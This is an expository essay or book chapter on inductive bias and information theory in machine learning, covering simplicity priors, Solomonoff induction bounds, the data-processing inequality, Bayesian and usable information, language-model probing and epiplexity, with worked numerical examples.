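Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence that real data are simple and that real learners prefer simplicity. They compressed a text dataset, Amazon Review Full, to 393 megabytes and a speech dataset, LibriSpeech, to 8.36 gigabytes with an ordinary compression program. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed files were 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so some of the saving came from structure in the data rather than wasteful storage. The chance that uniformly random data would compress this far is less than one in 10^1,000,000,000. They also used trained neural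 networks to compress labels, and on most of the tables they tried, the compressed labels took up much less space than a plain list.

Wolpert could accept all of this, since he agrees that real problems are not uniform. It matters more whether a learner built for one kind of problem does well on others. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small vision network on the images. The network predicted well, even though its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless for these tables. They could guarantee most of this performance based only on how far they could compress the trained network.

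They also tested language models on number sequences made from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i goes from 0 to 3. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave a sequence exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for it got longer. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.

But GPT-3 had trained on a huge amount of text and may have picked up its preference for simplicity there. So Goldblum and colleagues generated strings of 100 binary digits with untrained GPT-2 networks, whose parameters were random. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random strings averaged 98.4, strings from untrained networks 98.0, and strings from trained networks between 46 and 61. With 100,000 strings from each source, the gap between 98.4 and 98.0 is too large to be chance,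 but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. By this measure, the networks got nearly all of their preference for simplicity from data and very little from their design.

Another experiment combined two image classifiers, a small network called GoogLeNet and a larger one called ViT-B/16. The combination averages their outputs and penalizes the weight given to the larger network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are fairly small image collections, and ImageNet is a large one.

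| Images | GoogLeNet (% correct) | ViT-B/16 (% correct) | Combination (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 72.0 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2 | 48.1 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet | 69.8 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

The combination matches the better network on two of the collections and falls three points short on CIFAR-100. Using a different large network, Swin-B, avoids that shortfall. So one learner can work for both small and large datasets, but people still chose the networks and decided which counted as simple.

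Choosing among models may not take much data either. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if 100 million models are tested on the same 20,000 examples and the best is picked, its error rate on new data will, with 99 percent confidence, be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. (The formula they print gives 2.4.) A choice among 100 million models conveys at most 27 bits, so it can cause little overfitting. They describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and say they cannot be sure that the pattern holds for all datasets.

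A more basic problem is that simplicity depends on the language you use. artint.info's *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives an example with three yes-or-no features that also works for the oatmeal. Suppose you describe each bowl with three new features:

- whether an odd number of "hot", "bright" and "smelly" are true
- whether exactly one of "hot" and "bright" is true
- whether exactly one of "bright" and "smelly" is true.

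The new features identify each bowl just as well as the old ones. Each set looks just as contrived when defined in terms of the other. For example, a bowl is bright exactly when an odd number of the new features are true.

Suppose two learners both prefer one-feature rules, but one uses the old description and the other uses the new one. They taste the four kinds of bowl that are either bright and smelly or dull and odourless, and find that the hot ones are tasty and the cold ones are not. The first learner concludes that hot bowls are tasty, while the second concludes that a bowl is tasty when an odd number of the old features are true. Each has found the only one-feature rule in its own description that fits, yet they disagree about all four remaining kinds.

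*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. It also notes that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule with how well it generalises. The textbook argues that this is less of a concern because people have developed languages and data formats that are useful to them, and a rule that is short in a useful language is more likely to be right. If so, a designer may already help a learner a great deal just by choosing how to describe its inputs.

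### Why every bias has a cost

*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) treats learning as a search for a target, such as the true labelling, among many candidates. It defines an algorithm's bias towards a target as its average probability of hitting the target minus the probability that a blind guess would hit it. The paper proves that an algorithm's biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero.

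For example, after five labels that fit "tasty when hot", the oatmeal learner with the softer assumption gives a probability of 82.5 percent to one way of labelling the three unseen kinds and 2.5 percent to each of the other seven. A blind guess would give each of the eight labellings 12.5 percent. The learner therefore has a bias of 70 percentage points towards the first labelling and 10 points against each of the others. These biases must cancel out because both sets of probabilities add up to 100 percent.

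Strong biases must therefore be rare. If a blind guess would hit a target one time in a million, an algorithm can have a bias of 50 percentage points or more towards at most two targets in a million. Without a bias towards a target, it does no better than blind guessing. *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* (Lauw, Macias and colleagues, 2019) adds that a strong bias limits how much an algorithm's answers can change with the data. An algorithm with the greatest possible bias towards a single answer gives that answer whatever the data.

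Like the no-free-lunch average, this sum counts every target equally, however unlikely. A bias against labellings that never occur does no harm in practice. Even when the favoured labelling is false, the loss in bits can be small.

### The price of an assumption in bits

Suppose a Bayesian learner mixes many hypotheses and gives the true one a prior weight of w. The probability it assigns to a sequence of outcomes is the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to it. This average is at least w times the true hypothesis's probability, because the other terms cannot be negative. Taking logarithms gives

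learner's total log loss ≤ true hypothesis's total log loss + log₂(1/w).

This limit holds for every sequence, and therefore in expectation, however long the learner keeps predicting. If w is 2^(−30), the learner's total loss over its whole future is at most 30 bits more than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. If a designer raises w to 2^(−10), the limit falls by 20 bits, to 10. In the earlier example of the drawer with two coins, w was one half, so the designer's message could never reduce the loss by more than one bit.

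At any point, the learner's extra loss so far is exactly log₂(q/w), where w is the probability it initially gave to the true hypothesis and q is the probability it gives now. If it eventually becomes certain of the truth, its total extra loss is log₂(1/w), so raising w from 2^(−30) to 2^(−10) reduces that loss by exactly 20 bits. But if the learner's other hypotheses make almost the same forecasts as the true one, q may hardly rise at all, and the designer's help is worth much less.

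A learner's losses from a poor starting assumption often come early. Suppose it is nearly certain that a sequence comes from a fair coin, and gives a weight of only 2^(−30) to the truth, a fixed pattern that determines every outcome. Each outcome that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, so the learner needs about 30 outcomes before it rates the pattern about as probable as the fair coin. Until then it forecasts close to 50 percent and loses about one bit per outcome. If the designer raises the starting weight to 2^(−10), the learner needs only about ten outcomes. Saving those 20 observations matters little if one arrives every second, but a lot if one arrives every winter.

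Giving a hypothesis more weight costs the others surprisingly little. To give one hypothesis a weight of 2^(−10), a designer has to shrink the other weights by only about 0.1 percent, which adds 0.0014 bits to their limits. Even if she gives that much weight to 500 hypotheses that all turn out to be false, she adds only about one bit to the learner's limit. But at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−10), so she still has to choose. And if she rules the true hypothesis out completely, w is zero and there is no limit on the loss. (Whose probabilities decide which weights are good is a separate question.)

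A good assumption can be worth far more to a learner that only approximates a Bayesian mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a trained model whose KL divergence from the ideal mixture is at most η, and shows that its expected extra loss is at most

1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The approximation error η is divided by w, the weight on the truth, so it matters most when w is small. If η is a thousandth of a bit, the limit is about 17 bits when w is 2^(−10) and about 1.7 million bits when w is 2^(−30).

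### What a universal learner loses without the design

With Solomonoff's prior, a hypothesis of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so log₂(1/w) is K. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the limit on the learner's extra loss is therefore proportional to the complexity of the true process. A learner with this prior will do well in any simple world without anyone telling it which one it is in.

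The same argument limits how much such a learner can lose by not having a particular design. Suppose a designer's forecasting program contains n bits of her own design. The universal mixture includes this program with a weight of at least 2^(−(n+c)), where c accounts for the rest of the program and depends on the programming language. The universal learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of the designer's program by at most n + c bits on any sequence, however long.

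Under an earlier limit, a design of L bits is worth at most L bits to a learner with correct probabilities. The new limit requires the universal prior instead of correct probabilities. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that, apart from such constants, the universal learner does at least as well as any computable mixture, even when the true process is not computable.

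For example, Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that takes 280 characters of code in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. That is 2,240 bits at eight bits per character. Over a million forecasts, a universal learner without this code would lose about 0.002 bits per forecast, plus each forecast's share of the constant.

The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody can build the universal learner. Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating Kolmogorov complexity with ordinary compression programs, but the universal learner's guarantee does not automatically carry over to an approximation.

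The constant c can also be large. The program fits in those 280 characters only because PyTorch supplies most of the code. In a language without PyTorch, c would have to include every part of the library that the program uses. Some designs are themselves very large. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, so even at one bit per parameter, the limit for a learner without them would be 175 billion bits.

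A limit on the total loss also doesn't determine when the losses occur. A learner that loses 500 bits at one bit a day forecasts blindly for more than 16 months. If ferry captains rely on those forecasts, passengers could be in danger during that time, even though the average loss eventually falls to zero. A designer who supplies those 500 bits at the start could prevent these early errors, which may be the only ones that matter.

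However, the limit on total errors can greatly overstate how many the learner has left to make. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* gives an example in which the overall limit is a million errors. After a single observation, a better bound limits the remaining errors to a small constant, because that observation contains nearly all of the true process's complexity. From then on, the bound depends on the complexity of the true process given the data already seen. A long design may therefore give almost no help to a learner whose first observation already contains it.

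### Information in individual strings

The data-processing inequality concerns random variables, but Kolmogorov complexity makes it possible to state a similar law for individual strings, with no probabilities for the data. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, defines the information that two strings have about each other as

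I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. Two copies of the same record of a million coin tosses have about a million bits of information about each other. Records of two separate series of tosses almost certainly have next to none.

Levin proves that if f is a fixed computable function, f(x) has at most a constant more information about y than x has. The proof compares x with the pair (x, f(x)). A fixed program can compute either from the other, so they have the same information about y, up to a constant. And f(x) alone cannot have more than the pair does, again up to a constant.

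Random processing doesn't help much either. If you add a random string to x, the probability of gaining k bits of information about y is at most a constant times 2^(−k).

The constant for a computable function depends on the function and can be large. For example, a program could ignore x and print y. Its output would have K(y) bits of information about y, however little x had, but the program would have to be about K(y) bits long. A designer who writes a program to process a learner's data can therefore add about as much information about the unseen data as the program contains, but no more.

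## When the learner's beliefs are wrong or its sample is small

A designer with no evidence of her own can still help a learner that misjudges what its data show. To see by how much, let p be the true distribution and let q(U|D) be the learner's forecast of the unseen outcome U from its data D. Expected log loss is entropy plus KL divergence, so the learner's expected loss is

H(U|D) + K,

where K is the KL divergence D(p(U|D)‖q(U|D)), averaged over the data the learner might see.

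Suppose the designer gives the learner her evidence E and also corrects its probabilities, so that it now forecasts with p(U|D,E). Its expected loss falls to H(U|D,E), and the gain is

H(U|D) + K − H(U|D,E) = I(U;E|D) + K.

The data-processing inequality limits only the first term, and K has no upper limit. For example, a learner that is certain its sensor is never wrong incurs an infinite log loss the first time the sensor is wrong.

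Help seldom removes every error. If a design M leaves the learner with an average KL divergence of K′, the gain is I(U;M|D) + K − K′. Bad advice can make K′ larger than K, and if the difference exceeds I(U;M|D), the learner ends up worse off.

### A sensor the learner misjudges

In the earlier valve example, the learner's sensor errs 20 percent of the time. Suppose the learner thinks it errs 40 percent of the time, and so gives each reading a 60 percent probability of being correct instead of 80. This raises its expected loss from 0.722 bits to 0.854, so the excess, K, is 0.132 bits. The designer can remove this excess without looking at the valve, by telling the learner the right error rate.

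| What the learner receives | Expected loss (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.854 | 0 |
| The correct error rate | 0.722 | 0.132 |
| The designer's reading | 0.416 | 0.438 |
| Both | 0.364 | 0.490 |

The designer's reading carries 0.358 bits of information about the valve for someone who has D, but on its own it saves this learner 0.438 bits. The extra 0.080 bits come from a fall in K, from 0.132 bits to 0.052, because the learner relies less on the sensor it misjudges when it has a second one.

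If the learner instead thinks its sensor errs only 2 percent of the time, its expected loss is 1.15 bits, and it would do better to ignore the sensor and always forecast 50 percent. Correcting this mistake reduces its expected loss by 0.43 bits per forecast, which is more than a learner with correct beliefs would gain from the designer's sensor.

The benefit of a correction can also grow with each forecast. Picking one error rate out of 64 takes six bits. If the learner would otherwise keep believing the rate is 40 percent, the message reduces its total loss by more than six bits after 46 forecasts and by 132 bits after a thousand. A more open-minded learner would need the message less. If it started with equal weights on all 64 rates and found out after each forecast whether the valve had been open, its total extra loss could never exceed six bits.

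### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, built a measure of information from the same parts. They wanted to make sense of *probing*. In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers a language model computes for a sentence. The numbers are a function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about nouns than the sentence does, and under mild conditions they contain exactly as much. So by Shannon's measure there is nothing for probing to find out, even though classifiers do much better with the numbers than with raw text.

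Their measure replaces Shannon's entropies with the expected losses of an actual learner. Suppose the learner has trained on a set of examples d and must predict X, with or without seeing Y. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

I_q(Y→X | d) = H_q(X | d) − H_q(X | Y, d),

where H_q is the learner's expected log loss when outcomes follow the true distribution. Each loss is an entropy plus an excess, so

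I_q(Y→X | d) = I(X;Y) + K₀ − K₁,

where K₀ is the excess loss without Y and K₁ the excess loss with it. This is the same as the formula for the gain from a design. The arrow is there because the order matters. Shannon's measure is the same in both directions, but Bayesian mutual information is sure to be so only if the learner's probabilities obey Bayes' rule.

Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. It is −0.15 bits between the sensor and the valve for the learner that thinks the sensor errs 2 percent of the time when it actually errs 20 percent of the time. Pimentel and Cotterell give a similar case. With two outcomes, it amounts to two independent fair coins and a learner that expects them to match two times in three. Shannon's mutual information between the coins is zero. By the learner's own probabilities, seeing one coin lowers its uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to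 0.92 bits, but its actual expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.08 bits.

### A function that makes data more useful

The data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure. In Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample, Y is a count with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of independent events in a fixed time. Call its mean θ. Then X is 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(Y−θ)),

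and otherwise 0. You could think of Y as the calls an office gets in an hour and of X as whether the manager sends for extra staff, which becomes more likely the further the count is above average. The learner knows this rule but doesn't know θ. The helpful function is f(Y) = Y − θ, which subtracts the true mean from the count.

Suppose the mean, θ, is 10 and the count is 12. A learner that receives the processed value, 2, correctly forecasts an 88 percent chance of extra staff. Another learner receives the raw count and initially considers means of 8, 10 and 12 equally likely. It forecasts 73 percent, even after using the count to update its beliefs about the mean. Anyone who knows θ can calculate the count from the processed value and vice versa, so the two carry the same Shannon information about X, but the processed value is more useful to the learner that doesn't know θ.

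Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that Bayesian mutual information cannot exceed Shannon's if the learner's forecast without Y is at least as close to the truth as the average of its forecasts with Y. They call this a weak assumption, but the valve learner violates it. The learner assigns its own sensor's reading a probability of 60 percent without the designer's reading and 73 percent on average with her reading, while the true probability is 80 percent. This is how her reading could save the learner more bits than it carries.

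With enough data, K₀ and K₁ usually shrink to zero, and Bayesian mutual information converges to Shannon's. For this to happen, the learner must consider the true distribution possible, and if the unknown quantity is continuous, the prior must also meet some smoothness conditions. If the learner has ruled out the true distribution, more data won't correct that error. Bayesian mutual information then generally converges to a form of usable information, which is the drop in loss that the best forecasts in the learner's set can achieve.

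Pimentel and Cotterell show that while a learner of the first kind is still learning, its excess loss equals the information that the next outcome will give it about the true distribution. In the earlier example of a drawer with one fair coin and one two-headed coin, a learner that has drawn the two-headed coin forecasts heads with a probability of 75 percent. It loses 0.415 bits when heads comes up, while a learner that knew the coin would lose nothing. Seeing heads raises the weight it gives the two-headed coin from one half to two thirds, which is also a rise of 0.415 bits on a log scale. If a designer identifies the coin in advance, the learner avoids the loss and learns nothing more about the coin from the toss.

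### What probes can read

Pimentel and Cotterell measured how the information available to a probe grows with its training data. Their probes were small neural networks that predicted parts of speech or grammatical relations between words in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. The training sets ranged from a single example to a language's whole collection of annotated sentences. For comparison, they used a forecaster that received no sentence and relied on how often each label had occurred.

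In English, the language model ALBERT made information easier to extract than the related models BERT and RoBERTa did. In the other three languages, fastText, an older method that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, was about as informative as BERT for parts of speech. Even random numbers, fixed for each word, came close to fastText once the probe had enough examples. This is expected under Shannon's measure, because the random numbers identify the word just as well as fastText's do.

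With very few examples, the probes for grammatical relations did worse with BERT and its relatives than a forecaster given no input. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that these models describe each word with many numbers, in which a probe with a weak prior soon finds accidental patterns. FastText helped even with so few examples. The negative values may partly come from using only the best-fitting setting of the probes' parameters instead of averaging over all settings, as a true Bayesian would. Averaging would probably have made the probes less confident and the values less negative.

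The same thing can happen inside a single model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes probes that try to read a language model's beliefs from its successive layers. In one set of results, the probes did no better than a uniform guess on any model up to layer 15. Later layers compute only from earlier ones, so whatever the probes found in the later layers was already in the earlier ones, in a form the probes could not read. The probes also introduced errors. They had trained on clean examples, and in noisy tests the beliefs they read from the upper layers were too sharp.

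### A projection that helps at every sample size

BERT's designers trained it on text that the probe never sees, so it is hard to separate the effect of processing from the effect of extra data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a case simple enough to solve. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The examples in each class form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred on a point μ for one class and on −μ for the other.

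The learner averages its N training examples from each class and assigns each new example to the class with the nearer average. This would be the best possible rule if the learner knew the true centres. Its averages approach those centres as N grows, so its error rate approaches the optimum, and any excess error is due only to limited data.

Before training, the designer applies a *projection* that replaces the d numbers with a smaller number, k. The projection keeps the direction that joins the two centres and discards some of the others. The discarded directions contain only noise, so the centres stay as far apart as they were. With the optimal classifier this would change nothing. For the learner, Turgeman and Tirer show that the error rate before the projection is approximately

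Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well separated the classes are, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. After the projection, k takes the place of d. The approximation is good when both are large. Since the formula rises with d, the projection lowers the error rate for every finite N. (This is for equal numbers of training examples from each class. With unequal numbers, they prove the same under some extra conditions.)

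Suppose S is 4, so the centres are four standard deviations apart, and the learner has ten examples of each class. With 400 dimensions, its error rate is about 21 percent. If the designer cuts the dimensions to 40, the error rate falls to 6 percent. A classifier that knew the centres would be wrong 2.3 percent of the time.

The improvement is so large because averages of ten examples are poor estimates in 400 dimensions. Each average typically lies about 6.3 standard deviations from the true centre, further than the centres are from each other. In 40 dimensions, the typical distance is two standard deviations.

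The relative improvement from the projection is small when the learner has almost no examples, because the learner is guessing with or without it. The improvement is also small when examples are plentiful and the learner is already close to the optimum, and it peaks somewhere in between. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this peak is higher when the classes are better separated, although easier problems might seem to leave less room for help.

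They looked for the same pattern in real images with added noise. For CIFAR-10, they trained one network on the noisy images and another on images that a denoising program had cleaned. For Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, they used an encoder that turns each noisy image into 256 numbers. The table gives some results for the weaker of their two noise levels.

| Images and processing | Labelled training images | Error without processing (%) | Error with processing (%) |
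|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, denoised | 1,000 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10, denoised | 5,000 | 60.4 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, denoised | 35,000 | 35.8 | 33.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoded | 5,000 | 80.0 | 48.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoded | 20,000 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoded | 50,000 | 40.1 | 36.6 |

On CIFAR-10, denoising removed 11 percent of the errors with 1,000 images, 18 percent with 5,000 and 5 percent with 35,000. The benefit rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. With stronger noise, the largest reduction was 14 percent, which also fits the theory. The encoder helped more than the denoiser, but on Mini-ImageNet the classifier that used the encoder's numbers was also a different and much simpler network, so that comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

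### Whether the choice of function carries the information

In both the Poisson and projection examples, someone had to choose a helpful function from a great many useless ones. Nottingham objects that this choice supplies information. The function in Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample subtracts the true mean, which the learner doesn't know. A learner that receives both the count, 12, and the processed value, 2, can work out that the mean is 10. Representations such as BERT's are learned from far more data than the examples people later apply them to, and Nottingham argues that those data should be counted too.

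The projection example supports her. If every direction for the line joining the two centres is equally likely in advance, even the best possible use of the 20 labelled examples gives an error rate of about 21 percent, so the nearest-average rule is close to optimal. If the designer keeps 40 dimensions at random, she also discards about nine tenths of the squared distance between the centres, and the error rate rises to about 40 percent. Reducing the number of dimensions does not help by itself. The designer's projection lowers the error rate to 6 percent because she knows which direction to keep.

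Turgeman and Tirer describe two ways the designer could know the direction of μ, both of which give her evidence that the learner did not use. She might have been told it, or she could collect many unlabelled examples and find the direction in which they vary most. With S equal to 4, the variance along the line between the centres is five times the variance in any other direction, so enough examples will reveal it. In some of their simulations they learned the projection from 50,000 unlabelled examples, and in others from five million, which brought the results closer to the theory.

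The image experiments are similar. The main denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean images that were not in the classifier's training set. A second denoiser, trained only on noisy images, worked about as well, but its training formula includes the noise level, which somebody has to supply. The encoder was trained on all the noisy images without their labels, so when the classifier had only 5,000 labelled images, the encoder had seen many more. With 50,000 labelled images, this advantage may have been small or absent, and the remaining gain may come from the encoder's design.

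A designer can help a learner by doing a calculation that the learner could have done itself, so Nottingham goes too far in writing that every processing function must be learned. A nearest-average classifier, for instance, does not use unlabelled examples even if it has them. A designer who uses those examples to build a projection improves the classifier's predictions without giving it any new evidence.

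### Turning corrections into information

Her objection has an exact form for learners that do make full use of their data. Let the unknown quantity θ be a random variable, and suppose the learner has the right prior for it. If the designer tells the learner θ, the average gain is the average KL divergence between the forecast for someone who knows θ and the learner's forecast. That average is also a conditional mutual information:

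average over θ and D of D( p(U|D,θ) ‖ p(U|D) ) = I(U;θ|D).

The gain looks like the correction of a mistaken belief when θ is fixed, but averaged over θ it is ordinary information, and the data-processing inequality limits it.

The valve shows how this works. Suppose a factory wires two thirds of its sensors correctly, and these err 20 percent of the time. It wires the other third backwards, and these err 80 percent of the time. A learner that doesn't know which kind it has should expect an error rate of 40 percent, as the misinformed learner did. If the sensor is wired correctly, a designer who reports the wiring saves the learner 0.13 bits per forecast, the same as before. If the wiring is backwards, she saves it 0.48 bits. The average is

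2/3 × 0.132 + 1/3 × 0.483 ≈ 0.25 bits,

which is exactly the information that the wiring adds about the valve for a learner that has the sensor's reading. The designer can supply it only if she has evidence about the wiring. If she knows nothing but the factory's proportions and the learner's own readings, she can add nothing.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, base a whole theory of learning on this equality. They show that the extra loss of an ideal Bayesian learner, averaged over a series of forecasts, equals the mutual information between the unknown parameter and the data, divided by the number of forecasts. For example, suppose each measurement is θ plus noise with a variance of one, and θ itself comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The total extra loss over T forecasts is then

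½ log₂(1 + T) bits,

or 3.3 bits after 100 measurements. A designer who knows θ can save the learner half a bit on the first forecast. After ten measurements she can save it only 0.06 bits on the next one, and after a hundred, 0.007.

### A distribution both sides accept

The correction counts as information only if θ has a distribution, and Jeon and Van Roy point out that the two main schools of statistics disagree about whether it does. Frequentists treat an unknown parameter as a fixed number, which carries no Shannon information. On that view, the function that subtracts the mean is fixed, the processed value depends on X only through the count, and the help is a correction. Bayesians treat θ as a random variable. The processed value then depends on θ as well as on the count, so the variables no longer form the chain that the data-processing inequality requires. *Large Language Models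 are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes the inequality as a theorem "about random variables under a specified joint distribution."

Nottingham's reply therefore requires both sides to accept a wider distribution that covers θ as well as the data. The factory's records might provide one for the sensors. A source is harder to identify for the mean of a process that happens only once, or for all the languages that people might have spoken.

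If the learner's prior for θ is wrong, Jeon and Van Roy's limit on its loss again includes a correction term, the KL divergence between the correct prior and the one the learner uses. In the example with noisy measurements, centring the prior on 3 instead of 0 adds 6.5 bits to the limit on the learner's total loss. You could treat the prior's centre as another random variable, but then you would need a distribution for that too.

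When the designer and the learner have different distributions, they also disagree about how much of the designer's help is information. Suppose the learner still thinks that two thirds of sensors are wired correctly, while the designer thinks 95 percent are. A report on the wiring is worth 0.25 bits by the learner's probabilities, all of it information. By the designer's probabilities, the report will save the learner 0.15 bits, of which only 0.06 are information about the valve. The other 0.09 come from correcting the learner's forecast from 60 percent to 77 percent, which the designer could do without looking at the wiring.

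## When the learner cannot compute everything its data imply

A learner can have the right data and the right probabilities and still forecast badly because it cannot finish the calculation. Encryption relies on this limit. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, anyone can encrypt a message with a *public key*, but only someone with the matching *private key* can easily decrypt it.

In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To encrypt a number below 33, you cube it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. The private key is the number 7. If you raise 31 to the seventh power and divide by 33, the remainder is 4 again. An eavesdropper without the private key can still read the message by encrypting every number from 0 to 32 and finding that only 4 gives 31.

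The *ciphertext* (the encrypted message) and the public key therefore fix the message, so

I(message; private key | ciphertext, public key) = 0.

The private key is useless to an eavesdropper with unlimited computation, because the public key already determines it. In the XOR code discussed earlier, by contrast, the key carried information that the scrambled message lacked. But when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody can try every message. An eavesdropper with no better method forecasts as badly as if they had never seen the ciphertext, and a designer who gives them the private key lets them read everything.

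### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information by what a limited forecaster can do with it. They start with a set V of predictors that the forecaster may use, such as all straight-line fits or all neural networks of a certain size. Let H_V(U|D) be the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees the data D, and let H_V(U) be the lowest without D. The *usable information* from D to U is

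I_V(D→U) = H_V(U) − H_V(U|D).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the forecaster always be able to ignore D, so usable information, unlike Bayesian mutual information, is never negative.

Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and the light is on when the switches are in different positions. All four combinations are equally likely. The learner sees both switches, but each predictor in V can use the position of only one. One switch gives no information about the light, so the learner can do no better than predict 50 percent, for a loss of one bit. Its loss would be the same if it saw neither switch, so the usable information is zero.

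Now a designer adds a third number to the input, which is 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match. Using that number, the learner reduces its loss to zero, so the usable information rises to one bit. The Shannon information was already one bit. Processing can raise usable information because the designer can do a computation that no predictor in V can do.

Usable information also depends on which quantity is being predicted from the other. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and multiplying two large primes seems to be one. If V contains only fast predictors, the primes give full usable information about their product, but the product gives almost none about the primes.

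You can estimate usable information by training the same model twice, once with the input and once without it, and comparing the log losses on new examples. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Checklist* with T5, a language model, on a dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The full sentences gave the model 0.97 bits about the answer. The words the two sentences shared gave 0.29 bits by themselves, which suggests that a model can partly predict the answer by counting shared words.

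These figures are for T5, and another model might extract more. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out that two encodings of the same data can differ for a limited predictor but be equivalent for a more capable one. For example, a ciphertext and its plaintext are equivalent for anyone who can decrypt the ciphertext.

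The choice of V needs care. In Xu and colleagues' RSA example, V is a set of language-processing functions, which can read plain text but cannot decrypt. If V instead contained every fast program, one of them would have the private key written into it and, for a fixed pair of keys, would predict the message perfectly. The ciphertext would then count as fully usable, even if nobody could ever find that program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that usable information limits how long a predictor takes to run, but not how long it takes to find.

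### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues want to separate what a limited learner can learn from a dataset from what will always look random to it. They use a *two-part code*, a way of sending a dataset to somebody else. You first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. Then you send the actual data x in a code based on those probabilities, which takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The expected total is

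|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest total. The two parts of its code define two quantities:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

*Epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", measures the structure that a learner with a given time limit can find. *Time-bounded entropy* measures what the learner still cannot predict.

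A record of a million fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is very short and assigns heads a probability of 50 percent on every toss. If the coin lands heads 98 percent of the time, the program is slightly longer and the time-bounded entropy falls to about 141,000 bits. For a pattern that simply repeats, both quantities are tiny. Epiplexity is large only when each extra bit of a long program reduces the time-bounded entropy by at least one bit, so it usually grows with the dataset. A regularity that saves a hundredth of a bit per record justifies up to 1,000 bits of program when there are 100,000 records.

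Given a large archive of ciphertexts and their plain texts, the best program contains the private key, so the key's length counts towards the epiplexity. The formal definition does not include the computation needed to find the key. The practical estimates are more realistic because they include the computation used in training.

Finzi and colleagues make those estimates by training neural networks, since nobody can search through all programs. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss on each new training example exceeds the final loss. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the loss falls slowly over a long stretch of training.

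The more rigorous method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and adds up the KL divergence between the two over the course of training. That sum is roughly the number of bits needed to send the samples to somebody who starts with the same untrained student and can use them to rebuild the trained one. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets by amount of structure in a fairly similar order.

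### How processing can create unpredictability

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string, which no fast test can tell apart from coin tosses except with a tiny advantage ε. Suppose a generator stretches k bits to n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that

H_poly(output) − H_poly(seed) > n − k − nε − c,

where c is a constant and "poly" means that the time limit is a polynomial in the length of the string. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million bits, the increase is close to 999,744 bits, if ε and c are small enough to ignore. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything.

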